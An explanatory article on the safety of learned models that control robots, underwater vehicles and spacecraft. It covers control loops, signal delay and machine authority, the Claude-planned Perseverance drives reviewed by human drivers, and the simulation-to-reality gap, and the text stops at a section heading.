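# Safety of learned models that control robots, connected devices, spacecraft and deep-sea vehicles

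## How a learned model comes to move a machine

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Engineers still control most machines with written rules, but learned models now also drive robot arms, drones and small submersibles, and researchers are testing them for lunar rovers. The model's output goes to an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical effect. Examples include motors, thrusters, valves, and the reaction wheels that turn a spacecraft by spinning the other way. Spacecraft and deep-sea vehicles are harder to make safe because nobody is close enough to step in when a command is wrong. Much of the experimental evidence comes from robots on land and in test tanks, where people can repeat a trial dozens of times and retrieve the machine afterwards.

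### One cycle of the control loop

All these machines run the same loop. Sensors take readings, and software uses them to estimate the machine's state, including its position, speed and tilt. A controller then chooses an action, and an actuator carries it out. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors measure next.

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an uncrewed submersible without a cable to a ship, may have to hold a constant height above the seabed so that its camera can photograph the bottom. In *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean*, Meyers and Mangelson (2025) describe a torpedo-shaped AUV called CougUV, which is steered by fins. They ran it over the sloping bed of Bear Lake in Utah in July 2025.

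The cycle begins when a Doppler velocity log, a downward-pointing sonar, sends sound pulses to the bottom and uses the echoes to measure the distance. An inertial measurement unit, a package of motion sensors, gives the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and how fast the pitch is changing.

To estimate an underwater vehicle's height above the bottom, the state estimate has to combine the sonar range with the vehicle's tilt. The Virginia Tech 690, the AUV in *Experiments in Underwater Feature Tracking with Performance Guarantees Using a Small AUV* (2022), sends out four sonar beams that slant 30 degrees away from the vertical. If the vehicle is level and five metres above a flat bottom, each beam travels about 5.8 metres. If the nose dips by five degrees, a beam that points forward shortens to 5.5 metres, and software that ignored the dip would place the bottom about 20 centimetres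 too close.

Suppose the vehicle is meant to stay five metres above the lake bed, but its estimated height is four. CougUV's controller uses the error in height to set a desired pitch, then uses the error in pitch to set an angle for the fins. Each correction is roughly $u = K_p e + K_d \dot{e}$, where $e$ is the error, $\dot{e}$ is how fast the error is changing, and the gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the vehicle reacts. A small motor then turns the fins. The force on a fin is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 A C_L \delta$, where $\rho$ is water density, $v$ is speed, $A$ is fin area, $C_L$ is a lift coefficient and $\delta$ is the fin angle. Doubling the speed quadruples the force at the same angle, and at a standstill the fins produce no force. As the fins turn, the nose comes up, the vehicle climbs, and the next echo returns from a slightly different piece of lake bed. The Virginia Tech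 vehicle takes ten such readings a second, so at two metres per second it travels 20 centimetres between readings.

CougUV has no forward-looking sensor, so no controller can respond to a ridge until the vehicle is over it. Meyers and Mangelson had to set a greater height above the seafloor to avoid collisions.

### Written rules, search, and learned policies

CougUV's controller is hand-written. People chose the formula and tuned its gains over more than 50 simulated runs, and anyone can use the formula to calculate the fin angle that a given error will produce. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho, 2025) describes controllers of this family as simple and robust in ordinary conditions, but says they need frequent retuning when the vehicle's motions interact strongly or its behaviour departs from the model.

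A planner that searches by fixed rules does more computation at each step. In model predictive control, a common version, the computer uses equations of motion for the vehicle to search for the sequence of commands that best meets an objective over the next stretch of time, such as minimizing distance from the target plus effort, without breaking a stated limit. It carries out the first command and searches again. People wrote the equations, the objective and the limits, so they can inspect all of them, but the quality of the commands depends on how accurate the equations are.

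A learned controller replaces formula and search with a policy, the part of a controller that turns what the machine senses into its next action. The policy here is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose numerical weights come from training. Wu, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Depth Control of Model-Free AUVs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one in simulation for the same seabed task. Every tenth of a second, the network takes in the last three distances to the bottom, the pitch, the vertical speed and the rate of pitching, and outputs a thrust and a torque. It needs more than one distance because a single reading gives the vehicle's height but not the slope of the seabed. The sonar can return the same distance over a rise and over a dip, even though the vehicle needs opposite commands. Wu and colleagues tried histories of one to nine readings, with ten runs for each length.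 Three readings performed best, and much longer histories made the control worse again.

In a simulated dive from two metres to eight, the learned policy responded in 7.3 seconds and overshot by about 0.2 metres. A model predictive controller with the exact equations of the simulated vehicle took 7.8 seconds and overshot by about 0.7 metres, though it settled closer to the target depth and its commands were smoother. That is a good result for a policy that started without any equations, but it comes from a simulator. The more important difference is probably in how well people can check the two controllers. A person can check a formula or a cost function line by line, but nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will output in a situation unlike those in training. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift.

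Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in simulation. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Tunçay and colleagues give a complete and recent example. Their policy takes in twelve numbers (errors in position and orientation, and the speeds of movement and rotation) and puts out six, the forces and torques it requests. The reward subtracts points for distance from the target, wrong orientation, large torques, fast rotation, and commands that depart from the recent average. That last penalty discourages the policy from rapidly reversing the thrusters, which may work in a simulator but not on real hardware. With thousands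 of simulated vehicles running at once on one consumer graphics card, the quickest method reached stable control in under three minutes. On a real vehicle in a tank, the best policy followed a spiral path with a typical position error of 10 centimetres, compared with 32 centimetres for model predictive control. Tunçay and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning could improve the model predictive controller. Motion-capture cameras in the tank also supplied the vehicle's position, which no AUV has at sea. The reward has no term for obstacles, so another part of the system would have to keep the vehicle clear of the bottom.

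### Where the learned model sits

A learned model can handle just one part of the control loop, such as perception or planning. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a perception system called ClearGrasp, in which a network predicts the surfaces of transparent objects that depth cameras misread, and a separate calculation then repairs the depth image. This raised a two-fingered gripper's success rate at picking up such objects from 12% to 72%. The survey also describes SayCan, a planning system in which a language model helps select the next skill from a list that the robot can already perform, but does not check afterwards whether the skill succeeded.

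A learned model can also control the actuators directly. In *CORL-AUV*, Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation whose outputs go straight to an AUV's six thrusters, and ran it in a bay in the US Virgin Islands. Conventional software still estimated the vehicle's position and speed. The policy of Tunçay and colleagues instead outputs the desired forces and torques, which a hand-written table divides among the thrusters.

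A learned model's position in the control loop determines what its errors pass through before they affect the vehicle's motion. An error in a direct-control policy reaches the thruster at once unless another program intervenes. An error in perception first passes through a controller that people can inspect, but even a flawless controller can act on a wrong estimate. If the model estimates the vehicle's height above the bottom as nine metres when it is really three, a controller set to hold five metres will try to descend four metres and drive the vehicle into the bottom.

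A vision-language-action model joins perception, planning and control in one network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into three parts. A visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers, a language backbone (a large model already trained on text) combines those numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement. *Rho* (2026), a current example, takes in several camera views, an instruction and the state of the robot's body, and generates a "chunk" of future actions, each a list of up to 32 numbers. Chunks save computing, but the robot moves for a while based on an old image. According to Gao and colleagues, π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions and carries out 16 of them (0.8 seconds) or 25 (0.5 seconds),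 depending on the robot, before it takes in a new image.

Even here the network seldom drives the motors alone. It typically outputs a target position, and a conventional feedback controller, much like the one in CougUV, adjusts the motor many times a second to move the joint towards that target. The design does tend to remove the plan that a separate planner would produce and a person could check, because a single network may pass only internal numbers from one stage to the next. Some newer models, including π0.5, output a written sub-task as an intermediate step.

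Most vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the recorded actions become the most probable output for the recorded images and instructions. The largest public collection that Li and colleagues describe, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Nobody has to write a reward function, which helps with tasks like folding laundry. But Gao and colleagues explain that a model trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the demonstrations. If half the people steer left around a rock and half steer right, the average path hits the rock. Decoders that sample one whole trajectory from several possible ones exist largely to avoid this problem, though the sampled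 trajectory may still be physically infeasible.

### Computing on board and links to the outside

An embedded computer is built into the machine it controls and is limited by that machine's battery, cooling and size. These limits hardly matter for hand-written control. CougUV's entire mission software, for example, used 27% of the processor and 8% of the memory of a small, cheap computer. Vision-language-action models are much more demanding. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives a typical time of 225 milliseconds per decision on a desktop graphics card rated at 575 watts. For a 130-watt board meant for robots, the paper calculates a theoretical minimum of 340 milliseconds, compared with 108 for the desktop card. The board is nominally slightly faster at arithmetic, but it takes longer per decision because a large network has to fetch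 its weights from memory each time, and the board moves data between memory and processor at less than a sixth of the card's speed. The desktop card took about twice its theoretical minimum in practice, so 340 milliseconds is an optimistic figure for the board. Computers that can survive the radiation of space are generally much slower than such boards.

The problem looks manageable on land. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), a board of the same family ran π0.5 on a real robot arm at about five decisions a second and was the most energy-efficient of the platforms that reached that speed. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measures the speed of 18 open models on two embedded platforms. Small policies are even easier to run on board. The 16-kilogram underwater robot in *AquaOrbit* (2026) does all its perception, decisions and control on board, and its cable carries only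 the commands to start and stop.

The other option is to put the model elsewhere and send it the sensor readings. The Internet of Things, meaning ordinary devices with sensors, a small processor and a network connection, often works this way. The loop may run from a moisture sensor in a field to a model on a distant server, then to a valve at the pump. One model may control thousands of valves. The machine needs less computing power of its own, but each decision has to wait for the network, and Gao and colleagues stress that the device must still be able to respond to emergencies by itself when the connection drops.

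A spacecraft can get at least some outside help by radio. Empty space absorbs none of the signal, so with good antennas a link can span the solar system, though the distance adds delay. Seawater absorbs radio strongly. Its dissolved salt makes it conduct electricity, so a radio wave sets up currents in the water and loses its energy as heat. At Wi-Fi frequencies the signal fades out within centimetres. Very low frequencies reach some tens of metres down, but they carry few bits and need enormous transmitters. AUVs therefore use sound, which travels for kilometres but some 200,000 times more slowly than radio, blurs into its own echoes, and carries at best some tens of kilobits a second over such distances. The Virginia Tech 690 has a radio modem, Wi-Fi, a satellite link and an acoustic modem, but only the acoustic modem is of much use once the vehicle dives. That modem is fast enough for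 a short status message but far too slow for live video, so the control loop has to run on board.

### Hazard, risk, safety and assurance

Hazard, risk, safety and assurance have narrower meanings in engineering than in conversation. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a heavy vehicle moving two metres above a coral reef. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same vehicle poses little risk in still water with a reliable sonar and much more in a strong current. No moving machine is free of risk. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, so somebody has to state those limits. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the risks do stay within them. A machine can be safe without assurance if it works well but nobody has shown why. Runtime assurance is a more specific term for a monitor that watches a controller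 during operation and overrides it near a stated limit.

### How physical action differs from text

A filter or a reader can usually stop a language model's harmful paragraph before it does damage, but a command to a thruster takes effect as soon as it arrives. Li and colleagues make this their first contrast with text-only models, and add that the outcome may be irreversible, since no content filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool afterwards. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a software agent that sends a payment also acts at once. Banks can often reverse payments, though, while there is no way to undo a vehicle's collision with a reef.

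A robot's surroundings also keep changing while its model computes, so a delay can make the model's output less useful. *CT-VAM* (2026), a study of a robot that pours balls, reports that slow computation leads to outdated observations, late corrections and less stable pouring. Gao and colleagues cite a clearer example from real-robot tests of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model that its developers compressed in two ways. The 4-bit version succeeded in 71.9% of trials, about the same as the original's 71.3%, but the 8-bit version, which stores its weights more precisely, succeeded in only 58.1%. The developers attribute the drop to extra conversion work, which slowed each decision and so changed how the robot and its surroundings interacted.

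Published computing times understate the delay between a camera image and the machine's response to it. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), on a model for drones, notes that its timings leave out the camera's exposure, data transfer, and the response of the motors and airframe. Producing actions in chunks adds more delay, because every action in a chunk is based on the same image. If computing takes 100 milliseconds and the machine starts a new action every 20 milliseconds, the first action in a chunk is based on an image 100 milliseconds old and the twenty-fifth on one 580 milliseconds old. An autonomous underwater vehicle moving at two metres per second travels more than a metre in 580 milliseconds.

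## What the model decides and what people can still check

An AUV that moves a metre based on an old image can correct itself when the next image arrives. A person on a ship or on Earth needs much longer to correct a vehicle, and the vehicle's decisions stand until then. A system's authority, in this sense, is the decisions it can carry out before a person can reverse them.

Whether a decision belongs to that set depends on two times. One is $T_h$, the time from the decision to harm that nobody can undo. The other is the time a person needs to respond:

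$$T_r = \frac{2d}{v} + t_{\text{data}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{contact}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $v$ is the speed of the signal, so $2d/v$ is the round-trip time. The other terms are the time to send enough data to reveal the problem, the time a person takes to decide, and any wait for the link to open. If $T_h$ is shorter than $T_r$, the machine has authority over that decision, even if its operators intended otherwise.

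A model has no authority over a machine if somebody reads its output before anything moves, however capable the model is. Even a simple timer has authority over a valve if it opens that valve on an uncrewed vehicle.

### How long a person needs to step in

*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, gives the average distance to Mars as 225 million kilometres. A radio signal travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so it takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. The distance varies widely, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, which describes two drives in December 2025, gives it as 362 million kilometres, or about 20 minutes one way.

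Rovers move slowly, but they can still get into trouble before people on Earth can respond. On 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, an average of 2.7 centimetres a second. At that speed, it would reach a rock half a metre ahead in 18 seconds. Sinking into sand takes longer, but a radio signal takes an average of 25 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth and back. In that time the rover could travel 41 metres, far enough to enter a sand trap and bury its wheels. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

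The signal's round-trip time is the minimum delay. Rover teams usually send one set of commands per Martian day, so many hours can pass before anyone corrects a mistake. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and operators stop sending commands for roughly two weeks.

Sound in seawater travels at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message from a vehicle six kilometres down takes 4 seconds to reach the ship, and a reply takes another 4. An AUV moving at two metres a second covers 16 metres in those 8 seconds. It would hit a rock wall five metres ahead after 2.5 seconds, before its first warning reached the surface.

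| Setting | One way | Round trip | Assumed speed | Distance covered in a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, average distance | 12.5 min | 25 min | 2.7 cm/s | 41 m |
| Mars, 362 million km | 20 min | 40 min | 2.7 cm/s | 66 m |
| Moon | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 28 cm/s | 0.7 m |
| AUV under 6 km of seawater | 4 s | 8 s | 2 m/s | 16 m |

The signal from Mars takes almost 190 times as long as the one from the seabed, but the rover is so much slower than the AUV that the two travel similar distances before a person can respond. The AUV has a further disadvantage, because a compressed 100-kilobyte photograph takes 80 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second. If the operator needs to see a picture before deciding, the round trip grows from 8 seconds to 88, and the vehicle travels 176 metres in that time.

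### Four levels of authority

Missions give software four broad kinds of work, each of which leaves people less to check than the one before:

1. Sorting data. The software labels, ranks or compresses what the sensors record, and people decide what to do about it.
2. Proposing a plan. The software writes a route or a schedule, and people check it before the machine carries it out.
3. Choosing goals on board within limits. People set the area, the permitted activities and the resources, and the software decides what to do and when. Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, describes a planned NASA mission of this kind, in which three small rovers will work out among themselves how to explore a patch of the Moon.
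4. Commanding actuators directly. The software's output moves a wheel or a thruster. LeLaR, a controller that its developers trained in simulation, has turned a small satellite in orbit this way.

The amount a person would have to read rises steeply along this list. A route of 246 metres in ten-metre steps has about 25 waypoints, and an engineer can compare each one with a photograph. A policy that issues ten commands a second for the same two and a half hours produces 90,000 commands, and most of them can't be interpreted without the sensor readings the policy received.

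The list is only a rough guide to authority, though. Software that only sorts images can still lose data permanently if it deletes images that the vehicle never transmitted. Software that directly controls a robot on a cable has very little authority as long as an operator is watching and can take over within a second.

### The Mars drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes generated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Human planners normally lay out these routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover begins a new set of instructions at each one.

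JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then worked from data on the slope of the ground and overhead images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path. It looked for faults in its waypoints, revised them, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for an earlier pair of rovers.

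The engineers ran these commands through a simulated copy of Perseverance, which NASA JPL calls a digital twin, and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to NASA JPL, the check ensured that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

People also reviewed the plan and changed it. The route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed more clearly in photographs from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not received, than in the overhead images. The drivers therefore divided the route more finely at that point. Anthropic describes the changes overall as minor. The claim in NASA JPL's summary that the AI created the route without input from human route planners may be true of the draft, but the route sent to Mars included the drivers'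 corrections.

A third system, AutoNav, made the final decisions about the route. AutoNav is the rover's own navigation software, and it steers around obstacles between waypoints. It builds a height map from the rover's camera images, compares possible paths across it and picks one. People wrote the procedure it follows. AutoNav has only the rover's own view and cannot plan far ahead, so it needs waypoints. NASA JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

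By the definition above, Claude, the learned model, had no authority over the rover, because people could reject any waypoint before sending it to the rover. AutoNav, which is hand-written software, had considerable authority, because nobody on Earth could cancel a turn in time.

The drives also did not reduce the effect of signal delay, because Claude ran on Earth. The benefit was in labour, as the engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long, though this is a forecast after two drives. The two routes add up to 456 metres, about 1% of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by 11 October 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Two drives without an accident are very little evidence of reliability. If 77% of such drives ended badly, there would still be about a 5% chance of two good ones in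 a row. Both drives also relied on the simulation, the drivers and AutoNav as well as Claude, so they cannot show how the model's first draft would have fared alone.

### Perseverance's On Board Planner

Perseverance has other software that makes decisions on Mars, and it has been in use much longer. For more than two years after landing, the rover followed a schedule that people on Earth had fixed in advance. On 5 October 2023 the mission switched to the On Board Planner (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*), which adjusts the schedule as it goes, based on current conditions and how long each activity actually took.

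Suppose a drive could take between 40 and 60 minutes. A fixed schedule has to allow the full 60, so a rover that arrives after 40 sits idle for 20 minutes and uses energy to stay awake. The On Board Planner can start the next activity at once or put the rover to sleep. Chien and colleagues report that idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity.

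Both articles call the planner artificial intelligence, a term that has included rule-based planning since long before neural networks became common. JPL's published design for the scheduler is rule-based, and none of it comes from training. The scheduler takes activities in a priority order set by people and places each one at a time that fits the limits on energy, temperature and other activities, without revising earlier choices. The result is good evidence that letting software decide timing can be useful, but it is not evidence about the safety of learned models.

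The planner can also choose only from activities that people have listed, within limits they have set. A bad choice might waste an afternoon or use more battery power than necessary, but the planner cannot send the rover somewhere nobody approved.

### Following animals in Monterey Bay

A project at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) gives a learned model more direct influence over a vehicle. The project aims to have underwater vehicles, including AUVs, find and follow deep-sea animals with little human oversight. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Deployable Artificial Intelligence for Exploration and Discovery in the Deep Sea* describes three algorithms. Two of them, the detector and the supervisor, scan live video for the kinds of animal they have learned to recognize, such as jellyfish and siphonophores (long, chain-like relatives of jellyfish). When they find one, the third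 algorithm, the agent, works with the vehicle's control software to keep the animal in view, moving slowly and staying far enough away not to disturb it.

The model steers the vehicle relative to the animal, while separate control software handles the vehicle's movements. If the detector mistakes drifting kelp for a siphonophore, the vehicle will follow the kelp.

The team trained the agent in a simulator and then had it practise on an artificial jellyfish in a tank ten metres deep. In October 2024 they took it into Monterey Bay, where it found and followed siphonophores, comb jellies and jellyfish. NOAA Ocean Exploration reports that the agent did both tasks "relatively well" but still needed work. The trials used MiniROV, a remotely operated vehicle cabled to the ship. The team chose it because such vehicles offer more control during tests, and a pilot could take over at any time.

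The reported sea trial of Triton, the project's AUV, tested a camera system. During a 69-hour deployment in July 2025, Triton zigzagged up and down through the water. Once a dive exceeded a preset duration, the vehicle surfaced to make contact and confirm its position, according to NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Depth Profile*. No one has yet reported Triton following an animal by itself at sea.

If the team moves the agent from MiniROV to Triton, the agent will have much more authority even if its code stays the same. On MiniROV, a pilot can correct a bad turn over the cable within about a second. No acoustic link is good enough to show what Triton's camera sees, so the next chance to correct a mistake there may come only when the vehicle surfaces. The dive timer would then be the main limit on how long a mistake could last. The timer is useful because it works whether or not the model detects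 a problem, but it does little to prevent a collision ten seconds into the dive.

### FLIP and AstroForge's planned mission

FLIP, a 480-kilogram Moon rover from Astrolab, will carry what its makers expect to be the first large language models to run on the lunar surface. It had not launched as of 16 November 2026. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gives late 2026 as the launch target for the rover's lander, Griffin-1, which is due to touch down in Nobile Crater near the south pole. NASA (2026) reported in October that the lander had passed a series of critical tests at JPL and then gone back to Pittsburgh for final assembly.

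The language models on Astrolab's FLIP rover will analyse data from cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that maps the ground in three dimensions. *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* (2026) reports that this should help the rover navigate safely and reduce the amount of data it sends home, with greater autonomy left to future missions. The published descriptions don't mention the language models driving the rover. Astrolab lists its control as semi-autonomous and "teleoperated with real-time telemetry", meaning that people drive it from a distance.

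HPE, which built the computer, has run language models on the International Space Station since 2024, but radiation at the lunar south pole is nearly three times as intense as inside the station. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *人类首次！超级计算机将登陆月球，还要跑AI实验*, reports that the main goal is to show that the hardware works in these conditions, and that the specific uses of AI are still unannounced. One planned experiment is location software from JPL, which Astrolab's chief executive, Jaret Matthews, describes as a machine-learning algorithm that matches the terrain around the rover to a stored map. This could matter more for safety than the language models do, because a rover that is wrong about its position by 50 metres may drive into a crater it was trying to avoid.

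At the other extreme, AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027 and send it no commands after it separates from the rocket. AstroForge says this will be the first mission to operate this way, as Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*. One attraction is that a spacecraft that needs no instructions could in principle continue its mission after losing contact with the company. AstroForge lost contact with its previous spacecraft, Odin, soon after launch in 2025.

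"Without commands" means that the spacecraft runs the mission without instructions from the ground, but its software could still consist entirely of written rules. How much authority the spacecraft has depends on whether it can receive commands. If the ground team keeps a working radio link but chooses not to use it, people can still overrule slow decisions, such as a course correction that will matter in a month. If the spacecraft cannot receive commands, people cannot overrule anything it does.

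### Does delay make learned autonomy necessary?

People often cite signal delay as the reason that distant machines need AI. The argument has more steps than it usually gets:

1. Some harms develop faster than a person can respond from a distance.
2. The machine cannot avoid those harms by slowing down or waiting.
3. People cannot foresee the situation well enough to send the right commands in advance.
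4. So something on board has to decide.
5. Rules that people have written cannot make the decision well enough.
6. A learned model can, at an acceptable risk.
7. So the machine needs a learned model.

The delay shows only that harm can happen before a person can respond, which is clear from the arithmetic for Mars and the seabed. Any other conclusion depends on the machine and its task.

#### Slowing down and waiting

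A rover on firm, level ground can usually stop and wait safely for hours, so operators could keep every decision on Earth. If Perseverance had halted every ten metres on its 246-metre drive to wait for approval, it would have needed about 25 approvals. At 25 minutes each, these would have added more than ten hours to a two-and-a-half-hour drive, even if every person answered instantly and the link never closed. The rover would have been no less safe but would have done far less science, so the delay makes autonomy useful, though not necessary, for a Mars rover on ordinary ground.

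Slowing down can give a person time to stop a vehicle before it hits something, but only some vehicles can go slowly enough. If a machine detects hazards at a range $R$, a person can stop it in time only if its speed is below $R/T_r$, where $T_r$ is the time it takes to send data to that person and get a reply. With a range of 20 metres and a round trip of 25 minutes, the limit on Mars is 1.3 centimetres a second, about half of Perseverance's average speed, which would be tedious but possible. Under six kilometres of water, where sending a picture and getting a reply takes 88 seconds, the same range gives a limit of 23 centimetres a second. A vehicle with thrusters can manage that in calm water. An AUV that steers with fins could barely turn, because at that speed its fins produce only about 1% of the force they produce at two metres a second.

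Some situations leave no time for a person to check a decision. Perseverance's landing in February 2021 took about seven minutes, but its signals took about eleven to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when the team heard that it had entered the atmosphere. An underwater vehicle filming an animal can't wait for instructions either, because the animal may swim away, but losing the animal means losing only a few minutes of video and does not harm the vehicle.

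#### Whether written rules are enough

The landing is also the best example of written rules handling decisions that had to be made on board, with no possibility of human help. The software timed the parachute's opening, compared camera images with a stored map, and steered towards safer ground. It followed procedures that engineers had written and tested in advance, so it did not need a learned model.

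AutoNav is a second example, with a much longer record. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) credits AutoNav's hazard detection for the rover's record distance. The On Board Planner is a third example. On Mars, then, hand-written software has made most of the decisions that could not wait for instructions from Earth, and has made them well.

The case for learning is much stronger where the machine has to recognize something. People can define a slope too steep for a rover using an angle and a few properties of the vehicle, but they have had much less success describing what a comb jelly looks like from every side in murky water. MBARI's detector learned this from labelled images, and the project probably wouldn't work otherwise. Claude's identification of boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital images is a similar task. Learning has a smaller advantage in control.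 The learned policy of Tunçay and colleagues followed its path more closely than model predictive control did, but the conventional controller could also do the job.

A mission that needs learned perception therefore does not have to give a learned model control of its thrusters. The detector finds the animal, and a written rule sets how close the vehicle may come. The rule still depends on the accuracy of the distance that the perception system reports, so a separate sonar that does not share the model's errors would help.

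The claim that a learned model can do the job at an acceptable risk needs evidence, even when there is no alternative to the model. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknowns of space travel and keep human passengers safe. A model could fall well short of that standard and still be good enough to follow a jellyfish. Only tests of a given model can show whether it is good enough for a given job.

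### Keeping people as the final decision makers

The Perseverance drives show why a person should stay in charge. The drivers changed the route because they had ground-level photographs that Claude lacked. Better models will not solve this problem by themselves, because no model can detect a ripple that the orbital images do not show clearly. Giving the model the ground-level photographs would fix this gap, but people who have driven the rover for years probably know of other gaps in its information that nobody has thought to write down.

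The stakes are another reason to have people approve Perseverance's routes. There is only one Perseverance, and nobody can tow it out of the sand. An error that would delay a delivery robot on Earth by ten minutes could end a mission that took a decade to build. Somebody also has to answer for the decision. A mission team can explain to NASA why it approved a route, whereas a list of model weights doesn't provide an explanation.

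For Mars drives, checking plans in advance adds little signal delay. The team has to send each plan anyway, and the delay occurs once per plan, however many waypoints it contains. It therefore seems sensible to keep the arrangement used for the December drives for now, even though Claude's draft was good.

Planning on Earth takes up time that drivers could spend on other routes, and it also loses time on Mars. Aerospace America reports a gain of more than 10% from the On Board Planner, which is one of the few figures for how much is lost by fixing a schedule on Earth in advance. Roughly that much science was being given up while people set the start times, and as far as the published results show, this did not make the mission any safer.

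A subtler problem is that review can stop catching errors even though the procedure stays the same. Claude saves time only if people can check its route faster than they could draw one. If 50 routes in a row are fine, the drivers will be tempted to skim the next one, and they would then easily miss a patch of ripples at the edge of a corridor. Teams could test for this by putting deliberate errors into some plans before review and counting how many the drivers catch. Without a measurement like this, a driver's approval is weak evidence that the plan was good.

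When harm can happen before a reply arrives, nobody can approve each action, so a promise to keep a human in the loop can't be kept. People can still set limits in advance, such as how long a dive may last, how close to the seabed the vehicle may go, and which activities are allowed. Triton's timer is one such limit, and it gives people on the ship a regular chance to call off the mission, but it depends on open water overhead. The AUV Ran, which disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2024, could not simply surface for instructions.

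## When the real machine differs from the training conditions

A dive timer ends the dive on schedule even if the vehicle is heavier than expected, but a learned policy is not guaranteed to, because its behavior depends on the situations it was trained on. Policies for spacecraft and deep-sea vehicles are trained mostly in simulation, and their first run in the real setting is often the mission itself.

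### Operating conditions, distribution shift, noise and faults

A controller's operating conditions are the environments, machine states and tasks for which people intend to use it. For an AUV that photographs the seabed, they might be depths down to 100 metres, currents up to half a metre a second, a battery at least 20% full, and the single task of holding a constant height. Even within these conditions, a policy can face distribution shift, the difference between the situations it meets in use and those it met in training. This would happen, for example, if training never included currents as strong as half a metre a second.

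The simulation-to-reality gap is the distribution shift that arises when a policy trained in simulation runs on the real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the difference between the two environments, such as an error in the simulated drag, from the difference in how well a given policy $\pi$ performs in them:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

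Here $J$ is the expected sum of rewards. No simulator is exact, but the performance gap can be small if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. The gap can be large even when the simulator is nearly exact, because training by trial and error may produce a policy that scores well only by exploiting those errors.

Sensor noise, distribution shift and broken hardware are different problems, although they can look the same to someone watching a vehicle go off course. For example, an AUV may use sonar to measure its height above the seabed. Sensor noise might scatter the readings by two centimetres around the true height, and a policy can be trained with the same scatter. Distribution shift occurs if the vehicle moves from hard sand to soft mud that absorbs part of each pulse. The sonar still works as designed, but its readings follow a pattern that was absent from training. The hardware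 has broken if water leaks into a connector and one beam stops working.

The silent beam also causes distribution shift unless the training included silent beams. Distinguishing the categories is still useful, because averaging several readings reduces noise but doesn't help a policy that was never trained on soft mud. Noise can also cause distribution shift. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators add random errors of a fixed size, while real errors vary with temperature, motion and surface, and successive errors are often similar.

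Many of the differences are in the machine rather than its surroundings. A battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than they did in the simulator. Motors also respond late, fail to move in response to very small commands, and wear out. Even safety mechanisms can add differences. If engineers cap the speed of the real robot but not the simulated one, the policy has to operate under a limit it was not trained with.

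The control loop can then make a small error grow. He and Xu (2026) point out in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that a policy's errors change what it observes next. An AUV that misjudges the drag may end up half a metre off its path and at an odd angle. The policy had little training in such positions, so its next command is likely to be worse.

### How domain randomisation works

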